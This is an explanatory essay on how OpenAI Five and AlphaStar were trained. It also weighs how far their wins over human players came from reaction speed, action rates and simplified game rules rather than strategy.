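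Surgery allowed OpenAI to move to a new version of Dota 2 only eight days before the match against OG. To check whether the method had drawbacks, OpenAI then trained a second system, called Rerun, from scratch under the final conditions. Training Rerun took about two months, from 18 May to 12 July 2019. (The paper's main text gives the end date as 12 June, but its appendix gives 12 July, which fits the two months.) Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 770 for OpenAI Five up to the OG match. A petaflop/s-day is one day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Rerun won more than 98 per cent of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five and was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

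Surgery therefore saved time but produced a weaker player. Berner and colleagues calculate that restarting after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of 10, though they admit that they would then have made fewer changes. They could not have started with Rerun, because its settings came from what they learned during the first run. Rerun's 98 per cent win rate comes only from games against OpenAI Five, so it is strong evidence that Rerun could beat that opponent but weaker evidence of how it would have done against human teams.

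One flaw of surgery was that it could rarely remove anything. Berner and colleagues describe 128 parameters left over from an abandoned experiment. A team member found by accident that setting them all to zero produced a better player, which won about 55 per cent of games against the unaltered version. Months of training had not produced this improvement, probably because the change won more games without earning more of the shaped reward, which the training maximised.

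The order of learning also mattered. The Divine Rapier is a powerful item that drops when its owner dies, so an enemy can take it. OpenAI Five first encountered it after months of training, without obvious trouble. When OpenAI included it from the start in the repeat run, the program's skill began to fall as it used the item more. When OpenAI repeated the run with the item banned, the program kept improving.

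### The planning horizon

OpenAI converted the discount γ into a length of time, the horizon H:

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the game time between decisions, 0.133 seconds. For a horizon of 180 seconds, 1 − γ must be 0.133/180, or about 0.00074, so γ is about 0.9993. A reward three minutes away then counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward ten minutes away for less than 4 per cent. With a horizon of 12 minutes, the reward ten minutes away counts for about 43 per cent.

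Berner and colleagues took a skilled program trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with several other horizons. Longer horizons produced stronger players, up to the longest they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes, though the gains shrank. They conclude that the training could correctly connect actions with rewards that far in the future.

This was an important result because many researchers, including those at OpenAI, had believed that such long games would need fundamentally new methods. The horizon describes which rewards counted in training, and a policy can learn habits that help later without predicting how, so the result does not show that the network predicted particular events 12 minutes ahead. Very long horizons may not have been necessary, since Rerun overtook OpenAI Five with a horizon of 6 minutes, compared with OpenAI Five's final horizon of 14 minutes.

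### Computing power

By the match against OG, OpenAI Five had used an estimated 770 petaflop/s-days, give or take 50. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the total is

770 × 8.64 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 6.7 × 10²² operations.

This figure covers only the GPUs that calculated changes to the network, which accounted for about 30 per cent of the cost. The GPUs that chose the actions took another 30 per cent, the processors that ran the games took 30 per cent, and the rest went on supporting machines. The figure also leaves out smaller experiments and false starts.

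Surgery makes the total harder to compare with those of other projects, because researchers usually count only the final training run. If OpenAI had restarted halfway through, the earlier months would not have been counted, even though the computation was the same. Berner and colleagues advise taking the 770 figure "with a large grain of salt". Rerun's 150 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.3 × 10²² operations, are a better guide to the computation needed to train such a player once the designers know what to build. That figure also covers only the GPUs that calculated the changes.

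## How was AlphaStar trained to play StarCraft II?

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar's neural network to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games. Copies of that network then played one another for 44 days in a "league", where DeepMind trained some copies to beat all the others and some only to find weaknesses. AlphaStar relied on human games throughout its training, unlike OpenAI Five, which started from random play. The details of the final version come from the 2019 paper by Vinyals and colleagues.

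### The network

AlphaStar received an overview map and a list of the units it could see. From these it had to choose what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before looking again. The network chose these parts one after another, taking into account the parts it had already chosen. The probability of a whole action is therefore a product, for example

P(attack there with these soldiers) = P(attack) × P(these soldiers | attack) × P(there | attack, these soldiers)

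where the bar means "given". This let the network choose among about 10²⁶ possible actions without comparing them all at once.

DeepMind picked the design by testing how well different networks learned to imitate humans. It measured this by their win rate against the "Elite" built-in AI, the strongest level that does not cheat. Each row of the table adds one part to the network in the row above:

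| Part added | What it does | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | | 0% |
| Action delays | chooses when to act next | 7% |
| Pointer network | picks units directly from the list | 36% |
| Transformer | relates each unit to all the others | 71% |
| Scatter connections | put the information about each unit at its place on the map | 87% |

Like OpenAI Five, AlphaStar used an LSTM as its memory. The full network had 139 million parameters, but it needed only 55 million to play. The rest belonged to the value function, which estimates the likely result and is used only in training.

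### Learning from human games

The recorded games came from players rated above 3,500, roughly the top 22 per cent. DeepMind trained a separate network for each race.

A player's next action is hard to predict partly because two good players in the same position may have different plans, such as an early rush or a large economy. DeepMind therefore gave the network a summary of the player's strategy, called z. The summary listed the first 20 units and buildings the player made, in order, and which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the whole game. With z as an input, a single network could learn many strategies, and DeepMind could select a particular one by supplying the matching z. DeepMind left z blank in 10 per cent of cases, so the network also learned to play without it, as AlphaStar did on the ladder.

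DeepMind then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. In matches between two Protoss players, this raised the win rate against the Elite AI from 87 to 96 per cent. On the ladder, the imitation networks reached ratings of 3,947 as Terran, 3,607 as Protoss and 3,544 as Zerg, which on average put them above 84 per cent of players.

That is impressive for a program that had only copied others, but it is more than 2,000 points below the players it copied last. A likely reason is that an imitator's small mistakes lead to positions that strong players rarely get into, so it has few examples to follow there.

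How well imitation works also depends on which moments of the games the network is trained on. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt at the Chinese company Tencent to rebuild AlphaStar's methods with far less computing power. The team's first imitation network beat the Elite AI in 68 per cent of games. They then trained the network on fewer moments in which the player waited or gave an all-purpose order, and more in which the player used a rare ability, and the win rate rose to 85 per cent.

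### Why random exploration fails

Reinforcement learning can only reward actions that the program tries. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. To benefit from aircraft, it would have to construct the right buildings, produce the aircraft and control them well, in a precise sequence over thousands of steps. A program that tries only part of this spends its money on aircraft it cannot use and loses more games. Training then teaches it to avoid aircraft, even though using them well might win more games.

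OpenAI Five had a similar problem with the monster Roshan, which OpenAI solved by making Roshan easy to kill in some training games. StarCraft II has too many strategies for DeepMind to adjust the game for each one. Human players had explored the game for years, and their recorded games contained examples of strategies that worked. DeepMind wrote in October 2019 that without some prior knowledge, a system would have "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies, even with a strong league.

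### The reward and the penalty

In the second stage, the game's reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no discount, so a win after thirty minutes counted as much as one after five. Unlike OpenAI Five, AlphaStar got no points for gathering resources or killing units.

DeepMind fed two kinds of reward to the agents it was training to become the final players, one for the result of the game and others for following a human strategy. It drew a z at random from the human games and compared it with what the agent built. For the build order, it measured the difference by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. Each of these extra rewards applied only 25 per cent of the time, and in some games the agent had no z and chose its own strategy.

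DeepMind also penalised every agent for moving away from the policy that it had learned by imitation. The penalty used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

KL = Σ π_human(a) × log( π_human(a) / π(a) )

π_human is the imitation policy, π is the current policy, and the sum runs over all possible actions a. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical.

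In a made-up example, the imitation policy builds aircraft 20 per cent of the time and ground units 80 per cent. If the new policy cuts aircraft to 10 per cent, the divergence is 0.04. If it cuts them to 0.1 per cent, the divergence is 0.88, about twenty times as large. The policy can therefore favour some strategies over others, but it incurs a large penalty for giving one up completely.

### Learning from each game

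During training, AlphaStar's value function, which estimated its chance of winning, used both players' observations. If a sensible attack ran into an army hidden in the fog, an estimate based only on AlphaStar's observations would have been too high beforehand, and the loss would count as evidence against attacking. With the opponent's observations included, the estimate would already have been lower, so the loss would count less against the attack. AlphaStar did not need the value function to play, so this gave it no hidden information in matches. In a test against a fixed set of opponents, programs trained with the opponent's observations won 82 per cent of games on average, compared with 22 per cent for programs trained without them.

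Another problem was that the training data came from slightly older versions of the policy. AlphaStar's game-playing machines fetched the newest network every ten seconds, and the training process used each batch of data twice. An algorithm called V-trace corrects for the difference by multiplying each update to the policy by

ρ_t = min( 1, π(a_t) / π_old(a_t) )

If the current policy is half as likely to take an action as the policy that produced the data, the update counts half as much.

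DeepMind added a new method, the "upgoing policy update", or UPGO. It changes the network's parameters θ in the direction of

ρ_t × (G_t − V(s_t, z)) × ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t, z)

The last factor is the direction that makes the action a_t more probable. V(s_t, z) is the value estimate, given everything the agent has observed so far and its z. If G_t is higher than this estimate, the action becomes more likely, and if it is lower, the action becomes less likely. UPGO calculates G_t as follows:

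- G_t = r_t + G_{t+1}, if the next action turns out at least as well as expected
- G_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}, z), if it turns out worse

where r_t is the reward after action a_t. To judge the next action, UPGO adds the reward that follows it to the new value estimate, and compares the total with the estimate from before the action.

UPGO follows the actual game for as long as the program plays well. At the first bad action, it switches to an estimate of how the game should have gone from there.

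For example, suppose the value estimate is 0.1 before a good opening move and 0.2 after it. A second good move raises the estimate to 0.5, and then a blunder lowers it to −0.6 and the game ends in a loss. Judged by the final result of −1, the opening move looks bad. UPGO stops before the blunder and gives the opening move a G of 0.5, which is 0.4 above the original estimate, so the move becomes more likely. The blunder itself still counts as bad. In a game with thousands of actions, this prevents one late mistake from counting against every earlier move.

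DeepMind tested agents trained with these methods against the same fixed opponents. With V-trace alone, the average win rate was 49 per cent. Adding TD(λ), an established method for training the value estimates, raised it to 73 per cent, and adding UPGO as well raised it to 82 per cent.

### How much the human games contributed

DeepMind measured how much human data contributed by removing parts of it and training again. It rated the resulting programs on an Elo scale, like the one used in chess. On DeepMind's scale, a program that never acts scored 0, the game's "very easy" AI 418, and its Elite AI 603.

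| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with the strategy summary z as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the program was worse than the very easy AI. Reinforcement learning that started from the imitation network but used no human data after that gained only 84 points over imitation. Most of the improvement came when DeepMind kept using human data during reinforcement learning, through the penalty and z.

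The experiment was small, with one map, only Protoss players, and 10¹⁰ steps per run. At the speed of AlphaStar's main training, which lasted 44 days, each run would take a little over two days. The result shows that a program without human data learned very slowly, but it might have learned to play well with more time.

### Why self-play can go in circles

Suppose a program learning rock-paper-scissors always plays rock. If it trains against itself, it learns to play paper. Training against paper teaches it scissors, and training against scissors brings it back to rock. Each version beats the one before, so the program seems to be improving, but the fourth version is the same as the first.

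Fictitious self-play avoids this by training the program against an equal mixture of all its past versions. After rock and then paper, the pool is half rock and half paper. Against this pool, scissors would win half its games and lose half, while paper would win half and draw half, so the program stays with paper. It switches to scissors only once paper makes up more than two-thirds of the pool. As the pool grows, it approaches equal shares of rock, paper and scissors. No choice can beat that mixture on average, so it is a "Nash equilibrium", a strategy that an opponent cannot exploit.

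StarCraft II has similar cycles. Vinyals and colleagues searched AlphaStar's whole league for sets of three agents in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each at least 70 per cent of the time. They found about 3 million cycles that included at least one exploiter, and about 200 made up only of main agents.

Fictitious self-play handles cycles but wastes many games on old opponents that the program already beats almost every time. DeepMind therefore developed *prioritised* fictitious self-play, which chooses opponents according to the program's win rate against them. If x_B is the program's win rate against opponent B, then

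probability of playing B = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C)

where the sum covers every opponent C in the pool. The function f sets the priorities. DeepMind mainly used (1 − x)^p, which favours the hardest opponents, and sometimes x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about the same strength.

Suppose that there are three opponents, and that the program wins 90 per cent of its games against one, 50 per cent against another and 10 per cent against the last. With an exponent p of 2, the shares are:

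| Win rate x | (1 − x)² | Share of games | x(1 − x) | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 23% | 0.25 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 76% | 0.09 | 21% |

The exponent 2 is only an example, since Vinyals and colleagues don't set a value for p in their formula. DI-engine, an open-source library that reimplements the league, also uses a square in its *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*.

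Under the squared rule, the program plays three-quarters of its games against the opponent that usually beats it. This matters because a rare strategy that beats the program barely affects its average win rate, so a program trained for a good average could fail to learn a counter. But a program can learn little from an opponent it almost never beats, so DeepMind used x(1 − x) instead for struggling agents.

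DeepMind compared several ways of choosing opponents. The last column shows the program's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions by priority | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half by priority | 1,540 | 71% |

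Plain self-play produced an agent almost as strong as the one trained with the half-and-half mixture, but the self-play agent lost more often than it won against at least one earlier version of itself. A ladder rating might not reveal this weakness, but an opponent who happened to use the right strategy would benefit from it immediately.

### Main agents and exploiters

DeepMind's other change was to train agents specifically to expose weaknesses. It compared them to friends who help a player practise by using one particular strategy, rather than trying to become good all-round players. The league trained 12 agents at a time. At intervals, DeepMind saved a frozen copy of each agent, called a "player", as an opponent for others. By the end, the league had created almost 900 of these players.

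| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3, one for each race | 3, one for each race | 6, two for each race |
| Aim | beat everyone | beat the main agents | find weaknesses of the whole league |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% all saved players by priority, 15% old main agents and main exploiters that still beat them | current main agents, or older versions if the current ones are too strong | all saved players by priority |
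| When they save a copy | every 2 billion steps | after beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | after beating all the saved players in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Reset to the imitation network | never | after every save | after 25% of saves |

An exploiter can be useful without being a good player. A surprise attack that beats a main agent reveals a weakness, even if it might fail against any opponent who expects it. Once the league has saved a copy of the exploiter, the main agent keeps playing against that copy until it learns a defence. The main exploiter is then reset to the imitation network and looks for another weakness, which might require a completely different strategy.

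At AlphaStar's training speed, 4 billion steps took about 22 hours, so a main exploiter had less than a day to get from imitating humans to beating the main agents. Han and colleagues point out that the league exploiters kept getting stronger during training even though they restarted about every two days. The imitation network therefore had to be good enough for a restarted exploiter to catch up quickly, which is another way the league depended on human games.

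The version of AlphaStar that beat TLO and MaNa in December 2018 came from an earlier league without these fixed roles. DeepMind trained it for 14 days and gave agents individual aims, such as beating a particular rival or building more of a certain unit. Each agent played the equivalent of up to 200 years of StarCraft II. Quick, risky rushes were common at first but disappeared as other agents learned to stop them. Later agents built more workers, or sacrificed two flying units to disrupt the enemy's economy. Human players had similarly discarded old strategies over the years.

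### Did the exploiters help?

DeepMind trained smaller leagues with and without exploiters and compared them:

| League | Elo of the main agents | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

The last column measures how well one league does against another when each uses its best mixture of agents. It is low when the other league can find a strategy that the first cannot counter.

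Both kinds of exploiter made the main agents stronger, by 284 Elo points in total. A lead of that size means winning between two-thirds and three-quarters of games, depending on which version of the paper's rating formula one uses. The exploiters strengthened the league as a whole much more, which fits their purpose of covering more strategies.

The test somewhat favours agents that trained with exploiters, because they had already faced similar opponents. DeepMind calculated the Elo ratings using a set of opponents that included 20 league exploiters from the full training run. Like the experiments on human data, these were also limited to one map, one race and a short run.

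DeepMind also tested the full league against 17 strategies that it kept out of training, such as an early attack with cannons. It trained separate agents to follow these strategies, and AlphaStar's main agents beat more of them as training went on. The main exploiters became less successful over time, which suggests that weaknesses in the main agents were getting harder to find. The agents trained on the 17 strategies are a better test than the league's own players. But DeepMind chose the strategies by hand and trained those agents with similar methods, so they can't replace people trying to beat AlphaStar.

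### Computing power

Each of the 12 agents used 32 of Google's third-generation tensor processing units, or TPUs, which are chips designed for neural networks. Half of them chose actions in 16,000 simultaneous games, and the other half updated the network. The whole league therefore used

12 × 32 = 384 TPUs

for 44 days and ran 192,000 games at a time. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the three types of agent add considerably to the computing cost. Later researchers have tried to reduce it, for example with the more data-efficient exploiters of *Minimax Exploiter* (2023).

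With less computing power, the league that Han and colleagues built at Tencent processed data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. It had one main agent and four exploiters. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used only a narrow range of units. The exploiters could not become strong enough in the time available to threaten the main agent. Limited computing power may not have been the only cause, because all the agents played as Zerg, which left fewer strategies to discover.

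To fix this, Han and colleagues added more human knowledge. They trained six extra imitation networks, each on human games featuring a particular unit or strategy, and used them as starting points for new exploiters. They also wrote rules for some critical situations, such as which units to build against certain enemies. After 57 days, the improved system, which did not have to move a camera, won 11 of 12 games against two Grandmasters and all 24 against two players from Master, the league below.

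### How the method differed from OpenAI Five's

| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | random play | imitation of human games |
| Reward | the result, plus points for gold, kills and other events | the result, plus rewards for following human strategies |
| Discount on later rewards | yes | no |
| Opponents | current version in 80% of games, older versions in 20% | a league with exploiters |
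| Main algorithm | PPO | V-trace, TD(λ) and UPGO |

Vinyals and colleagues point out that OpenAI Five relied on hand-designed rewards and scripts for some decisions, but AlphaStar also needed expert knowledge. Its designers chose to summarize a StarCraft strategy by its first 20 units and buildings, and they acknowledge that this choice required knowledge of the game. OpenAI's team put its own understanding of Dota 2 into the rewards, while DeepMind got most of its human knowledge from recorded games.

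When researchers removed this help, a small version of OpenAI Five rewarded only for winning or losing still learned to play much better than a scripted bot, but AlphaStar without human data could not match the very easy AI. One possible reason is that a Dota 2 player has a hero who can fight from the start, whereas a StarCraft player must first build an economy and an army. The experiments differed in length and scale, so they don't settle the question.

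Vinyals and colleagues accept that AlphaStar's imitation stage needs many human demonstrations, and so only works in fields that have them. StarCraft II has hundreds of thousands of recorded games because many people play it and the game saves every action. Few real-world activities are recorded so completely, and there are no demonstrations for a problem that nobody has solved.

AlphaStar's dependence on human data also affects how much of its strategy was its own. Imitation cannot account for its final strength, because league training raised its rating by more than 2,000 points. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional player who advised DeepMind, described its strategies and style as "entirely its own". But AlphaStar learned its first strategies from people, and the penalty kept it from straying too far from them. Its success is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve and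 recombine strategies humans already know, but much weaker evidence that a program could have discovered those strategies on its own.

Programs for other games need less human data. *AlphaDefect* (2026) describes a program for Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which the player fights computer-controlled enemies. For part of its training, half the data came from games in which the program chose its own moves, starting from situations that human players had reached. This program was not significantly stronger than one trained without human data, though it used a wider variety of strategies. AlphaStar had to learn human moves as well as human situations, and it needed a variety of strategies to win because a StarCraft opponent can switch to any strategy that AlphaStar has forgotten how to beat.

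## How much of the winning was speed and simplified rules rather than strategy?

A program can beat a good player without making better plans. It may see more of the game than a person can, act faster or more accurately, or play a reduced version of the game that suits it. OpenAI Five and the two versions of AlphaStar had these advantages in different amounts:

| | OpenAI Five against OG | AlphaStar, December 2018 | AlphaStar on the ladder |
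|---|---|---|---|
| View | everything its team could see, at once | everything its units could see, at once | full detail only inside a camera view |
| Delay | 217 ms on average | 350 ms on average | about 110 ms, plus an average of 370 ms between observations |
| Limit on actions | 7.5 a second for each hero | looser than on the ladder | 22 in any five seconds |
| Game | 17 of 117 heroes, some items removed | one race, one map | all three races, four maps |

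Speed probably helped AlphaStar a great deal in its wins over TLO and MaNa, but it does not explain the slower version's Grandmaster ratings on the ladder. OpenAI Five is harder to judge, because OpenAI published no test of it with slower reactions or a narrower view.

### OpenAI Five's reduced game

OG had to choose from the same 17 heroes as OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues also removed a few items and power-ups that let a player control several units at once, because they were technically complicated to support. The rules had been even narrower in 2018. In June, both teams had to use the same heroes and nobody could become invisible. In the August exhibition, each team still had several couriers to carry its items instead of the usual one.

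The small hero pool made it much easier for the program to choose its heroes, because OpenAI could estimate the chance of winning for every possible pair of teams in advance. With 117 heroes there would be about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ pairs, more than four billion times as many and too many to work through. In the first game against OG, the program's estimate of its own chances rose from 52.8 to 65.1 per cent as soon as OG picked its first hero, and OG's next two picks raised it further. These estimates came from games between copies of OpenAI Five, so they are not forecasts of a game against people. But they suggest that OG's picks reduced its chances before play began, in a version of the game that OpenAI Five had trained on for months and professionals did not normally play.

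Early tests suggested that a larger pool would have slowed training only modestly, but OpenAI never trained a full-strength player on one.

Scripts made some of OpenAI Five's strategic decisions. Each hero bought items and improved its abilities in a fixed order that OpenAI's staff had carefully prepared, and other rules controlled the courier and decided which items to keep ready for use. A good human player changes these choices to suit the opponent. Berner and colleagues believe that the program would eventually have played better without the scripts, so the scripts were probably a handicap by the end. Because the scripts chose what to buy, OpenAI Five's wins don't show whether it could plan its own purchases.

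### What OpenAI Five saw and how fast it reacted

A Dota 2 player sees part of the map at a time and has to click to look elsewhere or to check the temporary effects on a hero. OpenAI Five received all of this information at every step, including up to ten effects on each visible hero and the time left on each. It also received exact distances and estimates of when approaching projectiles would land.

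Its reaction time followed from the way it processed the game. The program received observations once every four frames, so a surprising event could wait between one and four frames before the program saw it. The game then ran for another four frames while the network chose an action. The total was five to eight frames, and at 30 frames a second the average was

6.5 × 33.3 ms ≈ 217 ms

with a range from 167 to 267 ms. Berner and colleagues compare this with a typical human reaction time of about 250 ms.

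*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* takes the view that these differences did not significantly bias the comparison with humans. In support of this, the program received only information that a human could also obtain, and it lacked a few small details that humans can see. It also aimed many of its spells imprecisely, using a coarse nine-by-nine grid, and had trouble with the geometry of one hero's main ability, which creates a long wall.

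But the gap in reaction time was probably wider than 33 ms. The human figure comes from controlled experiments, and Berner and colleagues admit it is likely too low for a real game, where a player must notice the event among many others and decide what to do. OpenAI Five's delay was the same however busy the screen was. All five of its heroes could also respond to the same event at once, whereas a human team may need one player to warn the others.

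These advantages matter most in large fights, which OpenAI Five relied on heavily. Human players are often cautious when a hero is low on health, but the program seemed to judge very precisely when attacking with such a hero was still worth the risk. That may be good judgement, but one would also expect it from a player that knows every health total and distance exactly.

The program's record is the best evidence for OpenAI's view. It acted on every fourth frame throughout the project, yet in August 2018 it lost five of its eight listed games against casters and professionals. Its three wins took 25 minutes or less, and its losses all took more than 35. It then depended on winning early fights and could not recover if it fell behind. Between October 2018 and April 2019 it won all twelve of its listed games against professional teams, including three that lasted more than 35 minutes. By then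 it had learned to avoid fights and gather resources when it was losing. Since its rate of decisions had not changed, speed alone cannot explain the improvement. Some of the improvement may still have come from better control in fights, which its interface made easier.

### AlphaStar's bursts in December 2018

The version of AlphaStar that beat TLO and MaNa had no camera to move and in effect played on a screen zoomed all the way out. DeepMind argued in January 2019 that it had won through better decisions, not through its view of the map, faster clicking or quicker reactions. AlphaStar had shifted its attention between areas about 30 times a minute, much like the two professionals, and had averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO.

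Five days later DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure in its chart was high partly because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's "effective APM bursts" were sometimes higher than either player's.

Rick Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, studied those bursts for AI Impacts, a group that researches AI progress. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar's fastest five seconds reached 495 APM, while MaNa's reached 615. MaNa's higher peak came early in the game, when he was switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar's peak came in battle, when it was moving units into position, concentrating fire on the weakest enemies and lifting others off the ground so that they could not fight.

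Korzekwa then examined 15 recorded games between professionals, choosing players with a reputation for speed:

| Fastest five-second bursts | APM |
|---|---|
| Professionals, outside combat | often 550 to 600 |
| Professionals, in combat | mostly 200 to 350 |
| Lowest combat peak he found for a winning professional | 215 |
| Lowest peak with which AlphaStar beat MaNa | just under 500 |

He found 14 occasions when AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions per minute for five seconds of combat, and six when it passed 500. He could not say with confidence that any human had exceeded 400 to 450 in combat without unnecessary clicks inflating the count. He concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match, and that it had probably won through speed.

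Korzekwa's method was rough. He is not an expert player, he judged by eye which moments counted as combat, and his software sometimes placed events a few seconds off, which matters in a five-second window. But the difference between 200 to 350 and almost 500 is large, and DeepMind's own clarification supports his finding. DeepMind's averages could not support its conclusion, because a player can have a low average over a whole game and still be much faster in the battle that decides it.

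The effect of the map view is harder to assess. DeepMind trained a camera version for seven days and reported that it was almost as strong as the version without a camera, according to an internal rating based on games against other programs. MaNa then beat the camera version. Korzekwa noticed that it seemed less able to deal with events on opposite sides of the map, which suggests that the camera made a difference. However, it had trained only as long as the agents that beat TLO, and those agents had lost 94 per cent of their training games against the ones that beat MaNa. Short training may therefore have contributed as much to its loss as the camera did.

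### Why equal APM is not equal speed

The actions-per-minute (APM) counter gives a pointless key press the same weight as a perfectly aimed attack. Professionals make many unnecessary actions. When Korzekwa tried adding unnecessary actions against the game's built-in AI, his APM rose from 50 to 130, and he played about as well as before.

Some useful actions are also easy to repeat. Korzekwa describes a burst of 600 actions per minute by Serral, a leading professional, who made many of them by pressing or holding down one key to turn a group of larvae into soldiers. These actions required no aiming or separate decisions.

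A program trained to win has little reason to waste actions. StarCraft II also reports *effective* actions per minute, which leave out some of the padding. Vinyals and colleagues published both measures in 2019 for the ladder version of AlphaStar and its human opponents. The last two columns are calculated from their averages:

| Race | AlphaStar: all / effective | Humans: all / effective | AlphaStar: share effective | Humans: share effective |
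|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 / 183 | 260 / 174 | 92% | 67% |
| Protoss | 205 / 187 | 234 / 165 | 91% | 71% |
| Zerg | 259 / 211 | 317 / 205 | 81% | 65% |

With every race, AlphaStar took fewer actions than the humans, but its actions were slightly more effective. A rule that gave both sides the same number of actions per minute would therefore have favoured AlphaStar.

Even the effective count does not solve the problem. The highest human figure was 4,166 actions a minute, or about 69 a second, which can only come from automatic key repeats. The count also does not measure accuracy. AlphaStar specifies which unit to attack, whereas a human has to find it in a crowded battle and click on it.

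### The limits on the ladder version

For the ladder games, DeepMind worked with professionals and Blizzard to make the conditions more equal. AlphaStar could carry out at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. That is

22 × 12 = 264 actions a minute,

but this number is not comparable with a human's APM. In its October 2019 post, DeepMind explains that one AlphaStar action can include selecting units, giving an order and choosing a target, which the game may count as three. The limit could therefore allow up to 792 APM on the game's counter. On the other hand, AlphaStar had to use one of its 22 actions each time it moved the camera, and the game does not count camera moves in anyone's APM.

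The Protoss version's effective action rate stayed below 503 a minute 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 739 for its human opponents. Vinyals and colleagues describe AlphaStar's peaks as substantially lower than human peaks. Their figures do not separate combat from other play, so human key repeats could account for much of the difference. Korzekwa's impression is less thorough but more useful here. He looked at some recordings from people who thought they had met AlphaStar on the ladder, and the fastest bursts reached 380 APM, outside combat. That would put its combat speed close to the human range.

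The camera was also only a partial restriction. AlphaStar received the position and owner of enemy units outside the camera view, but not details such as health. It could select its own units anywhere on the map, which humans can do only by assigning groups to keys in advance. It could aim more accurately than a person outside the view, but less accurately inside it. The interface listed some facts that humans have to remember or work out, such as how long a visible unit must wait before it can attack again.

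AlphaStar's reactions were not especially fast. It took about 110 ms to act on an observation, and it controlled the time until its next observation, which averaged 370 ms. If that interval had always been exactly 370 ms, an unexpected event would have gone unnoticed for 185 ms on average, making the average reaction time about 295 ms. Some intervals lasted seconds, which would make the true average longer, but AlphaStar could also observe more often during a fight.

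TLO approved these conditions. He wrote that AlphaStar's control was excellent but did not feel superhuman, and that it no longer always noticed everything when he attacked in several places at once. He knew the game well and had played against the earlier version, but he was also on the AlphaStar team and an author of the paper. He considered whether a human could "theoretically" match its control, which is an easier standard to meet than whether humans actually do. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that no definition of a fair real-time match between a human and a computer is universally accepted.

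### What happened when DeepMind changed the limits

DeepMind also trained separate agents with different limits on their actions and rated them against the same set of test opponents. Here 100 per cent is the limit used on the ladder:

| Limit on actions | Elo |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the limit on actions per minute lowered the agent's score by only 4 points. At a tenth of the original limit, or about 26 actions a minute, the agent was still far stronger than the game's Elite AI, which scored 603. An agent limited to about one action every two seconds cannot be winning through rapid control.

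Allowing more actions made the agents weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that with more actions available, an agent spends its training perfecting its control of units instead of learning a variety of strategies. Each agent had the same short training run, so a fast agent might catch up with longer training. Giving units too many orders can also directly reduce the damage they do, according to an article on Game Developer, a site for the games industry. The article compares two bots for the original StarCraft, one averaging 207 actions per minute and the other 3,397.

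This experiment is good evidence that the ladder version did not depend on a high number of actions, but it is weaker evidence about the December matches. The agents with low limits had learned to play within them, whereas the agents that beat MaNa had learned to use fast bursts and might have lost without them. The test opponents were also all programs, and a burst that another program can answer might still overwhelm a person. Finally, the experiment changed only how many actions the agents could take, not how precise each action was.

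DeepMind tested the camera more narrowly, using an agent that had only imitated humans. The agent beat the Elite AI in 96 per cent of games without a camera and 87 per cent with one, so the camera roughly tripled its losses. DeepMind's January results suggest that further training can recover much of the lost performance.

### Can strategy be separated from execution?

Older bots had no speed limit and were still weak, which is one argument for AlphaStar's strategic ability. But AlphaStar could have planned far better than those bots and still have needed its speed to beat MaNa. Their weakness therefore doesn't support the claim, made by a commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, that AlphaStar could beat humans under any equal limit on actions per minute.

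A StarCraft player replying to the LessWrong version of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* questioned the distinction between speed and strategy. The player argued that people can click fast enough to control units one by one, but in a real game they cannot work out what to do fast enough. On this view, AlphaStar's control in battle was a kind of fast thinking. This is a fair point about tactics, since choosing the right target among dozens is a decision. But these split-second decisions differ from choosing an army or timing a second base, which require the planning over minutes that people doubted computers could do.

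Speed and strategy also depend on each other. AlphaStar built large numbers of Stalkers, mobile soldiers that are more effective when controlled precisely. A Stalker army may be an excellent choice for a player who can rescue each wounded Stalker in time, but a poor one for anyone else. If AlphaStar chose Stalkers because it was fast enough to do this, the strategy was sound, but a human could not win by copying it.

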